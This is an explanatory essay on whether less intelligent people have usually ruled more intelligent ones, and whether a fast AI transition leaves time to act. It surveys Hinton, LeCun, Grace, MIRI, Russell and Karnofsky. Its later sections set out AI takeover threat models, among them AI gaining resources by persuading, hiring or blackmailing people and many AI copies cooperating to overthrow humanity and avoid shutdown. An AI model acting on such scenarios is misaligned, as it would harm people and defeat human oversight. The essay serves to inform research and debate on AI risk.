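# Do the less intelligent usually rule the more intelligent, and does a fast AI transition leave people time to act?

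## What the claim says and what its words mean

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), argues that people may lose control of AI because there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Others reply that history has many examples, since kings, generals and managers have long ruled people more intelligent than themselves.

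Hinton made the remark on CNN in May 2023, the week he left Google (Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*), and repeated it at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). The AI researcher Toby Walsh, writing in Information Age in 2025, pointed out that US presidents are not smarter than all US citizens, but granted that in broad terms "Hinton has a point". George Burt, a reader from Glasgow, went further in a letter to the Guardian (Withers and Burt, 2025, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). Citing slavery and political oppression, he wrote that any gap in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed is irrelevant to how well such systems work.

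The historical claim, as it can be called, is stronger than either of these. It is the claim that history is largely a sequence of less intelligent parties ruling more intelligent ones. This requires rule by the less intelligent to be the normal pattern, while Walsh's example requires only one citizen who is cleverer than the president, which is trivially true.

The disagreement is about two questions, whether greater intelligence brings control and whether the speed of change helps or hurts the people who hold control now. Those people hold it through law, ownership, armed force, computing hardware and the right to approve decisions (their "levers"). An answer to the first question does not settle the second. Someone who believes the less intelligent have always ruled the more intelligent can still fear that a sudden change would leave the rulers no time to adapt. Others may believe that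 the more intelligent party wins in the end, but that a slow enough change would let people decide what that party is like.

### Two meanings of "intelligent"

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, complained to the journalist Leslie (2023), in *FLASHPOINTS #12*, that Hinton had "not defined his terms", making it very difficult to know what he meant. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to most of Hinton's critics. Two definitions are in common use, and whether the historical claim holds depends on which one is used.

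The first is cognitive ability, meaning skill at reasoning, learning and solving abstract problems, as intelligence tests measure it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) trace the modern test to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave children 30 short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits. A current descendant, the Stanford-Binet test, covers fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. Scores are stable over a person's life and predict academic performance well. Because an IQ score only shows how far someone is from the average of a comparison group, which is set at 100, Legg and Hutter judged IQ useless for machines that might outperform people many times over.

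The second is goal-achieving ability: success at reaching one's goals in many different settings. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what the existing definitions had in common and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, in this usage, is anything that acts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks the result among the closest things researchers have to a consensus. Legg and Hutter also gave it a mathematical form:

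$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment in the set $E$ of all environments a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The sum matters for this debate because success in one environment, however great, adds only one term to the score.

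A theoretical physicist would very probably outscore her country's head of state on a test of abstract reasoning. But he signs the laws she must obey, and his government can close her laboratory. If intelligence means cognitive ability, the historical claim is true of this pair.

The comparison reverses if intelligence means success at reaching goals. He wanted the office, a friendly legislature and a rival out of the way, and he got all three. She wanted a larger grant and did not get it. By this measure his record is far better than hers, and saying that the less intelligent of the two rules the other is close to a contradiction. It is not quite one, only because the definition requires success in a "wide range" of environments. A man who inherited a throne may get his way at court and fail at everything he tries elsewhere, and Legg and Hutter's sum would then give him a low score despite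 his power. So in the second sense, the claim is still defensible for people who owe their power to birth or luck, but it is much harder to defend for anyone who had to compete for power through elections, a party or an army.

The opposite mistake is to infer intelligence directly from success. Legg and Hutter observe that if we measured intelligence by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

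The two senses matter because arguments about AI tend to switch from one to the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers using roughly this chain: (1) AI passes human-level intelligence; (2) something vastly more intelligent can model, predict and exploit lesser minds; (3) people therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it; and (4) the imbalance of power exposes them to manipulation and catastrophe. An AI could satisfy the first step by outscoring everyone on tests of reasoning, but the third requires an AI that is better than people at getting its way when they resist, including in politics and commerce. Whether the first ability brings the second is a factual question that the definitions cannot settle. Human history is a relevant precedent if future AI resembles the physicist, but it offers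 little guidance if AI resembles a physicist who is also a better politician than any head of state, because hardly anyone has ever ruled such a person for long.

### Ruling, being served and being left unharmed

Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, including by directing other people. Control is the narrower ability to decide what another party does, and to correct or stop that party when it does something else. A rich hermit has power even though he controls nobody, and a prison guard who controls dozens of people may have very little power outside the prison.

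These definitions rule out some of the proposed counterexamples. Rachel Withers, who wrote the other Guardian letter, offered coronaviruses as a case of something "pretty dumb" that regulates human behaviour. Hinton had already answered that example in *The godfather of AI*, where he told Lazarus (2023) that the virus makes no decisions about what should happen and is "not in charge." He is right, on this meaning of control. The pandemic changed what billions of people did, but the virus had no instructions for them and no way to correct anyone who disobeyed. Burt's example, slavery, is a clear case of control because the slaveholder gives orders and punishes disobedience.

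The one exception Hinton allows is a baby's control of its mother. He told Lazarus that it works because the mother is wired to find the crying unbearable and cares about the baby's welfare, and that the difference in intelligence is smaller than the one he expects between people and AI. By August 2025 he was recommending it to AI developers as "the only model we have", Fortune (2025) reported from a conference in Las Vegas. But a baby cannot overrule its mother about bedtime or replace her with a better one. It gets what it needs because she wants to give it, so it would be odd to say that the baby rules her.

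Serving someone is also different from doing them no harm. Most people do no harm to most ants, but they don't serve them either. Walsh notes that apes and ants now depend on human goodwill to survive. He quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who told Life magazine in 1970 that once computers had control, people "would survive at their sufferance", perhaps as pets. A well-kept pet is unharmed and, in a way, served, but it controls almost nothing.

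Ruling someone, being served by them, and not being harmed by them are three different relations. Political philosophers have a reason not to accept the third as a substitute for the first. Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that no agent has the capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this definition to an imagined superintelligent governor and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its actions. A reader who cares only about welfare may find this too strict and be content with a benevolent ruler. That position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that humans would stay in charge.

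The bad outcomes can also occur separately. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists several things that could make an AI takeover a catastrophe: humanity loses control over its future, people lose the standing they need to lead flourishing lives, or humanity dies out. Humanity could lose control without dying out, so evidence that a stronger party usually spares a weaker one would be relevant to the risk of extinction but not to the risk of losing control.

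### Person, group and species

The example of the physicist and the head of state compares two individuals. Much of the evidence in this debate compares two groups, such as a conquering and a conquered society, and much of the support for Hinton's worry comes from comparisons between species. Applying results from one of these levels to another requires an argument.

Differences in intelligence between people are small compared with those between people and other animals. The more and the less intelligent person both speak a language, can read the same law, and can guess fairly well what the other is trying to do. Hinton describes a wider gap when he compares human supervision of advanced AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and he adds that the real difference could be much greater. Even the five-year-old belongs to the same species as the adult and will close most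 of the gap by growing up.

The word "intelligent" misleads more than it helps in comparisons between groups. Societies that overpowered others differed from them in knowledge, organisation and technology. Innate intelligence went unmeasured for most of history, since Binet's test dates only from 1905. Later scores would not fill the gap, because cultures emphasise different abilities, and Legg and Hutter call an objective comparison across them difficult and "perhaps impossible". Early tests also confused what people knew with how well they reasoned. Krakauer recalls questions about prime ministers, which psychologists later replaced with geometric puzzles for this reason. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes how efficiently someone reasons from the information they reason with, and notes that a person can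 be intelligent but uneducated, or the reverse. A society with ocean-going ships, written records and a standing army is more capable than one without them, but its members need not be more intelligent.

Groups also differ from the people in them. Walsh observes that no single person knows how to build a nuclear power station, although people collectively do, and he concludes that a kind of superintelligence already exists and has done no great harm. Bowkis (2025) makes a related reply to Hinton in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, arguing that states and large corporations can do things that no individual can, and that humanity already exerts control over them. This is a better counterexample than the baby, but a corporation consists of people, who can understand an order to stop and can refuse to go along with their colleagues. An AI system would not need to have human members.

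The intelligence gap is widest between species, but this comparison also has the fewest cases. Humans and apes provide only one outcome, which is thin evidence for a general law, though no other comparison involves a difference in kind of mind. AI may not fit neatly into any of the three sizes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that if AI progress accelerates sharply, the combined cognitive capability of AI systems would far exceed that of humanity. The comparison would then be between two populations, as when two societies meet, but the gap might be closer to the one between species.

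### Delegation and time

When people rule others who are abler than they are, they usually do it by delegating. Economists and political scientists call the one who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. (AI developers use "agent" for a program that acts on its own, and such a program is often an agent in the economists' sense too.) The agent usually knows more about the work, which is why the principal hires one. For example, a legislature that sets up a central bank does not understand monetary policy as well as the bankers do. In Rost's account, the arrangement works because the principal can still monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke the delegation.

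All of this requires the principal to have some understanding. The legislators need not be able to set interest rates, but they must be able to tell whether prices are out of control and whether the bankers' explanation makes sense. Rost argues that existing political theory rests on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal minds. If the gap is large enough, the relation may reverse, so that the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent, and monitoring stops working even though the legal right to revoke remains. This is an argument from theory, since no institution has yet faced such a gap. It does suggest examining whether rulers in historical cases could still see and judge what their abler subordinates were doing.

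In most of this debate, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though Walsh uses the word for the pooled knowledge of humanity. The transition is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in most work. Estimates of its length have varied enormously. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older introduction, describes a "moderate" case in which AI is still below a smart adult in late 2065 and far beyond Einstein in 2066, and a "fast" case in which AI goes from below human level to above it in days or weeks. The dates were only illustrations, and real progress has overtaken them, but the contrast between a year and a week still shows what is at stake in the argument over speed.

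For anyone who wants to act, the length of the transition matters less than the response window, which is the time between a clear warning and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Even an abrupt transition may leave a long window if the warning comes years before AI reaches human level, while a gradual one may leave almost no window if nobody recognises the danger until people have lost the means to change the outcome.

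People also disagree about when the window opens, because they disagree about what counts as a clear warning. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto. According to Field's report, he told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. A listener who found that convincing would conclude that the window was already open and might close before the end of 2029.

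## The case that less intelligent people and groups usually rule

People who make the historical claim usually mean cognitive ability when they say "intelligence". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a conversation in which he used a different definition, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded the point and added that, by his definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

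Legg and Hutter's formula counts performance in many environments. Stalin might not come first on it, since nearly everything he achieved as a ruler depended on the party, the police and the army of one state. But this supports Patel's main argument that such power comes from a person's position.

Patel then considers the narrower definition of intelligence, skill with abstract concepts. He writes that the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill, and that extreme power may correlate with it even less than with height. The comparison with height is a guess, since he gives no figures for it, but the first claim is clear without figures because physicists do not run the world.

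Patel's explanation is that power comes from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go, or Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, have given people the wrong intuition about power, because their designers set out to isolate strategic reasoning.

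Developers currently make AI more capable by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, but Patel thinks skill at these tasks is only weakly related to power. A system could write better software than any living person and still have nobody who follows its orders. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. One reader asked in reply to the essay whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The question is fair because power may depend heavily on intelligence even if the most intelligent person rarely gets it.

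Patel does not conclude that AI is safe. He expects automated firms to "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways". His precedent is industrial Britain. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. If Patel is right, people could lose most of their power without any AI outwitting a head of state. Investors would move their money to the firms that earned more, and those firms would employ few people.

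### Leaders and their staff

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, draws a more comforting conclusion from similar observations. In a 2023 social media post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. He wrote that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, yet the leaders still make the decisions and most of the staff have no wish to take over. LeCun expects developers to design AI to be like such a staff member. People would then remain the "apex species", by which he means the species that sets the overall agenda, even if it is not the smartest.

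LeCun repeated the argument to the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo, citing international politics as evidence that "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". Perrigo answered that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun replied that AI will have no such urge unless someone builds it in.

LeCun's description of human organisations is accurate. A finance minister's economists understand the economy better than she does, and they draft the budget she asks for. But lack of ambition is not their only reason. The treasury would ignore an economist who started issuing orders in the minister's name, and he would probably lose his job. LeCun's post also promises that developers will make AI resemble the contented adviser, but the way people behave in organisations is not evidence that developers can do this.

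LeCun has not changed his view since. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, asks whether AI will make discoveries by itself. LeCun answers that for a long time it will work like a staff of diligent research assistants, and that even if the assistants are better at research than the scientists, "we will still be their boss". He says this even though he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, which he thinks will take new ideas as well as larger systems. In May 2026, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he predicted that "everyone is going to be a boss", with AI agents as the staff, and that skill at managing people would matter less.

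The conversation with Manyika also leaves open how much control a boss keeps after getting out of the way. LeCun says that a good research manager hires the best people, points them in a good direction and then leaves them alone, because close supervision produces only the expected results. When Manyika asks whether people should treat the best AI systems the same way, LeCun replies that this would make sense only if the field already had all the main ideas it needs, which he doubts. His reply is about scientific progress rather than control. He also compares scientists and their AI to a supervisor and a PhD student, except that the student is supposed to become independent eventually. But the freedom a supervisor gives is part of how students become independent.

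### What a society adds to a clever person

One explanation for why position matters so much is that individuals achieve very little by themselves. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a present-day American of ordinary intelligence. Alice could take a whole day to fetch a pot of water. Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from other continents, and he can look up almost anything. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than Bob's own, produced most of what he enjoys. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice's people might hold an occasional meeting of several tribes.

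Alice and Bob belong to different societies, so comparing them doesn't show whether intelligence brings great power to someone who starts with the same shared knowledge as everyone else. Grace doubts that it does, because geniuses today live much like other people, and people with high IQs have only moderately higher incomes.

Her other example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace notes that the help of John von Neumann, a legendary mathematician, "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She thinks a few individuals may have halved the labour the project needed, but that they were more likely to be the people running it than the scientists. She is arguing against the expectation that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could quickly invent better weapons than a large organisation can.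 She says this is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand, because it confuses what one person can do with what a society can do.

If Grace is right, what an AI can do in the world depends on how society treats it. A person's power varies enormously with whether others employ her, pay her, listen to her or elect her president, and people may decide to grant AI few of these advantages. If a company owns an AI, sells its work and keeps the proceeds, the AI adds to the technology that everyone can buy but accumulates no fortune of its own. At most, Grace suggests, it might use the work to gain a little influence, for example by writing advertisements that also served its own ends.

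Web developer Maciej Cegłowski had argued along similar lines in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He said that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that this gets the comparison backwards. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) asks readers to picture a data centre with an Einstein on every server. The Einsteins start with all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and when one of them learns something, the others can learn it almost at once.

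Grace concedes much of this. She guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, so it is at least as likely to outperform them as the usual argument implies. She also makes an exception for achievements that depend on the best individual in a field. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first AI to solve a ten has overtaken all of society, even though it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. She also accepts that the total capability of AI systems matters. Systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

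So Grace's argument is strongest for a small amount of AI slightly above human ability, and weakens as developers run more AI. The Manhattan Project example shows how little one von Neumann could add to a hundred thousand people, but nobody knows how long the work would have taken a hundred thousand von Neumanns. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

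### People who refuse to cooperate

An AI that society had granted very little might still try to persuade people to give it more. Much of Cegłowski's talk is about why this could fail. Stephen Hawking, he said, could understand a great deal about cats and still be unable to get his own cat into its carrier. Einstein could use his arms, but he would have had to rely on force, and the cat might have resisted effectively. Cegłowski's last example is the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which the emus won by scattering whenever soldiers with machine guns approached.

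MIRI has the better argument in the exchange about cats. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there, as anyone else could. People are also far easier than cats to persuade, employ or blackmail by text alone, because they act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning. A shared language makes it easier for an AI to manipulate people as well as serve them.

Adam Elkus makes a stronger version of the argument, with people in place of the cats. In his 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, he borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out, and argues that its greatest source is other people. Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone. He needed accurate reports about whether Ukrainians would fight, but informants, spies and senior officers each told the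 person above them what that person wanted to hear. Elkus thinks a scheming AI would face the same problem, because it would have no body and would depend on people to act for it.

He adds that people are good at cheating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them, and fraudsters fill the internet with fake users and clicks, which would corrupt the data an AI relied on to understand people. Elkus asks why an AI should find it easier to take over the world than the American public health community, with all its experts and computers, found it to get the public to wear masks reliably during the Covid-19 pandemic, which it failed to do.

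These are good reasons to doubt stories in which everyone does what the AI predicts, but they are weaker support for the historical claim that the less intelligent usually rule. Putin's plan failed in Ukraine, yet he went on ruling Russia, so friction limited what he could achieve but did not transfer power to anyone less intelligent. Friction would also affect people trying to control an AI. Elkus remarks that human brainpower is evidently not enough to control even machines that most people believe have no minds. He meant this as a point about the limits of intelligence, but it is also a reason to worry about who would control a much more capable machine. He grants that his objections do not "decisively refute" the catastrophic scenarios.

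In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a more general reason why extra intelligence might stop helping. Errors grow the further ahead people predict, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Weather models, for example, easily beat simple methods over a few days but hardly beat them over much longer periods. Leaders of companies and countries make decisions whose results lie years away and depend on the reactions of many other people. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They also point out that firms and societies do not choose leaders for being the best thinkers.

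They also object to comparing AI with unaided people. In their thought experiment, one firm has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and its competitor consists entirely of AI. They doubt the all-AI firm would have much advantage, because both firms can use the same technical skill and neither can see far ahead.

The thought experiment leaves out speed and cost. An automated firm might forecast no better than its rival and still win because it decides in minutes, at any hour, and pays no salaries, which is close to the competition Patel expects. The essay is also partly out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote it when GPT-3 was a typical language model and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had worked mainly in games. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to train language models. The argument about the limits of prediction does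 not depend on any of that, and it remains the best reason to think a superintelligent strategist would be less dominant than a superintelligent chess player.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, and they regularly direct people more intelligent than themselves.
2. They can do so because power comes mainly from authority, trust and the accumulated resources of a society, and much less from one person's reasoning.
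3. Greater intelligence does not enable anyone to take these things at will, because other people are hard to predict and can refuse to cooperate.
4. AI will have only the authority, money and access that people grant it, and people will be able to take them back.
5. AI will not want more than people grant it.
6. Therefore people will stay in charge of AI that is much more intelligent than they are.

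LeCun accepts the conclusion. Patel accepts the premises about human power (1 and 2), but his prediction about automated firms is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Grace offers support for premises 2 to 4 but treats AI as a real danger.

Premise 1 is true, but it supports less than it seems to. In a country of 300 million people, someone more intelligent than 99 percent of the population is still less intelligent than about three million others. Even a country that chose its leaders mostly for intelligence would almost never have its most intelligent citizen in charge. Its leaders would have some subjects cleverer than themselves, even though they were cleverer than nearly everyone they ruled. So examples of brilliant staff under less brilliant bosses cannot establish that the less intelligent usually rule. Establishing that would require measuring the intelligence of leaders and the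 people they lead.

The conclusion about AI would follow even if the less intelligent don't usually rule, as long as many people have obeyed leaders less intelligent than themselves for reasons that would also apply to AI. Premise 2 gives those reasons and is well supported, at least for individuals. For example, a president has enormous power on the last morning of her term and very little the next day, though her intelligence hasn't changed.

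The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, about what AI could take and what people would give it. The evidence for premise 3 comes from differences between people, or from cats and emus, which people cannot talk to. A system far more persuasive than any politician might gain authority as politicians do, by winning trust. Grace sees this risk even in her optimistic scenario, where AI systems own nothing and cannot vote, but speak so movingly that people are always in danger of handing them power.

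Premise 4 would matter less if premise 3 were secure, but premise 3 is also weak because the people who grant authority to AI may profit from granting too much. A company that lets its AI spend money and sign contracts without asking may outcompete one that does not. After some years, it may have no employees left who could do the work, and its right to switch the system off would then be worth little. Similarly, a minister who can dismiss an adviser for becoming too powerful cannot dismiss the whole civil service at once and still have a government.

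If both of these premises failed, the conclusion would depend on premise 5 alone. If an AI could take power but never wanted to, people would still give the orders, as LeCun expects. But they would do so only because the AI allowed it, so they would be more like Hinton's baby than like a minister with clever staff.

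## The case that the more intelligent end up in control

LeCun expects developers to build AI that never wants power. I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, treated that as a condition that might not hold. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

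People often quote the line about the last invention without the condition that the machine be docile, as Walsh does in Information Age. But that condition makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation. In the paper, which he finished in May 1964, Good gave no estimate of how likely a docile machine was. He guessed that the machine would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain" (the value could be negative) because the human race might become redundant. He still opened the paper by writing that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

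Hinton's generalisation is a reason to doubt that people could manage without the machine's cooperation, but he has worded it in several ways. On CNN he allowed for a few exceptions, but Fortune (2023) reported that he told the Guardian the same week that he knew of none. The physicist and her head of state refute that version, if intelligence means cognitive ability. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes an interview in which Hinton asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for cases of a "much smarter thing" under the control of a "much less smart thing", and Kantrowitz answered that there were zero. This is the version worth testing, because presidents and their advisers are not a counterexample to it.

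Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, bases his argument on what happened to gorillas. About ten million years ago, he writes in *Human Compatible* (2019), the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now have no future except the one people allow them. His "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

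Russell thinks the problem can be solved. Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would want, developers have some say in what AI will want. His prediction that "the machine gets what it wants and you don't" applies only when a person and a superintelligent machine have conflicting goals.

### From solving problems to winning conflicts

Gorillas are much stronger than people, so strength can't explain why people ended up in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, attribute this to general intelligence. The first chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called *Humanity's Special Power*, describes intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Beavers can do this work when building dams, while people can do it for dams, vaccines and spacecraft, even though their ancestors never needed spacecraft.

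MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the same year, extends the argument to AI. Together the two works make roughly this case:

1. People dominate other species because they can solve problems of almost any kind.
2. AI will not stop at the human level of this ability.
3. AI well above that level would develop technology much faster than people.
4. A side with far better technology wins conflicts decisively.
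5. Therefore, if such an AI had goals that conflicted with people's goals, people would lose.

The evidence for premise 2 is good. MIRI points out that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Human brains also have limits that computers don't. A bigger brain needs a wider birth canal, which makes walking harder, but developers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

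To support premise 3, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. Each week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI considers this a minimum, since AI might also think better, and compares the resulting conflict to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century.

But research needs experiments, and fast thinking does not make cells divide or concrete set any sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which the fast-thinking scientists MIRI imagines would experience as twenty thousand years. MIRI accepts that testing would slow them down, but replies that they would plan as designers of space probes do, using simulations so that they need few real tests. It adds that they would prefer very small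 machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments more quickly. The point about planning is reasonable, but the one about tiny machines assumes that they can be made to work with few trials, and nobody knows whether they can.

MIRI also borrows a comparison from Russell, who describes the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than people. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start with the power stations, the armies and the data centres. A competent amateur would beat the best chess program if the program had only a king and two pawns. So an AI would have to acquire most of its resources during the conflict, by inventing things or by persuading people to hand them over. Premise 3, the least certain of the premises, therefore matters more than the chess comparison.

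MIRI's research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay is titled *The problem*, one commenter objected that such claims depend on very fast progress from near-human AI to superintelligence. The commenter would have been less critical of the more modest conclusion that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival is uncertain. The five premises support that conclusion much better than they support a figure of 90 percent.

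### Why human history may be the wrong sample

People who take this view can accept that kings and ministers have ruled cleverer people, but reply that the gap in intelligence was never as large as the one that could separate AI from humans.

Even if cognitive ability has little effect on power among humans, it may have an enormous effect when the differences are larger than those between people. Weight in boxing works this way. A few extra grams make little difference between fighters in the same weight class, but weight matters a great deal when a flyweight fights a heavyweight. Human politics has all taken place within the equivalent of one weight class, so it may not show the effect of larger differences in cognitive ability.

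Rulers and subjects also need each other. A brilliant engineer cannot replace a mediocre president without winning over many of the people who accept the president's authority. The president needs her skills, so he has a reason to treat her tolerably well. Both therefore do better by keeping this arrangement than by fighting over it.

Economists argue that a country that is better at making everything still gains by trading with a weaker one, because it can spend its limited time on what it does best. Some people hope that this principle, called comparative advantage, would give AI a reason to keep humans around. MIRI answers that the principle fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. Once people had cars, they needed far fewer horses, and they turned many of the surplus ones into glue. An AI that could run more copies of itself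 would have little reason to hire people if a copy did the same work for less than the cost of a person's food and housing.

The reply makes the historical claim much less reassuring, but it provides no evidence for the opposite view. If human history is no guide to large gaps in intelligence, it can't show that the more intelligent party wins across them either. The reply also applies less to AI that is close to human ability, because history does cover gaps that small.

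### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI would be dangerous even if it were only near human ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether the systems would succeed. Each system in his scenario can do what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer, and none has to be a genius.

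His argument depends on a difference in cost. Developers need far more computing power to train an AI than to run one copy of it, and after training they still have the hardware. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training a human-level AI would take $10^{30}$ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that a copy would need $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run:

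$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 320\ \text{million years}$$

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year, which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

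Both inputs now look dated. Karnofsky chose the training figure of $10^{30}$ FLOP for an AI built around 2036. The largest known training run Epoch AI has listed, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The same formula gives only about 160,000 copies for a year from a run of that size. But the computing power used for training has been growing fivefold each year. If that rate continued from Grok 4's release, a run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would arrive around 2030, six years earlier than Karnofsky assumed.

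The compute needed to run each copy is harder to update, because it was a guess based on the human brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, instead estimates the number of copies from tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would imply 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used many more tokens than that to do a day's worth of software tasks, which would imply between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. A calculation based on the brain gave about 100,000.

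These workers could do only the tasks AI could already do, so they were not equivalent to 7 million employees. The hardware has grown since, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power increased about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. But there may be fewer copies at first, because recent models do their best work when they spend a long time on each problem. This uses a lot of computing power, so the first AI to match top experts may be too expensive to run in millions.

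Speed can partly make up for numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of an AI, each thinking fifty times faster than a person. That would equal the total thinking time of about 50 million people.

So Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions was too high for 2025 but may not be for the early 2030s. The population is the easier part of his argument to defend, though, because small minorities have often controlled large, capable populations. On many Caribbean islands, for example, enslaved people greatly outnumbered slaveholders, who stayed in power partly by preventing them from organising. Whether AI systems could take control depends mostly on whether they could act together and avoid being switched off.

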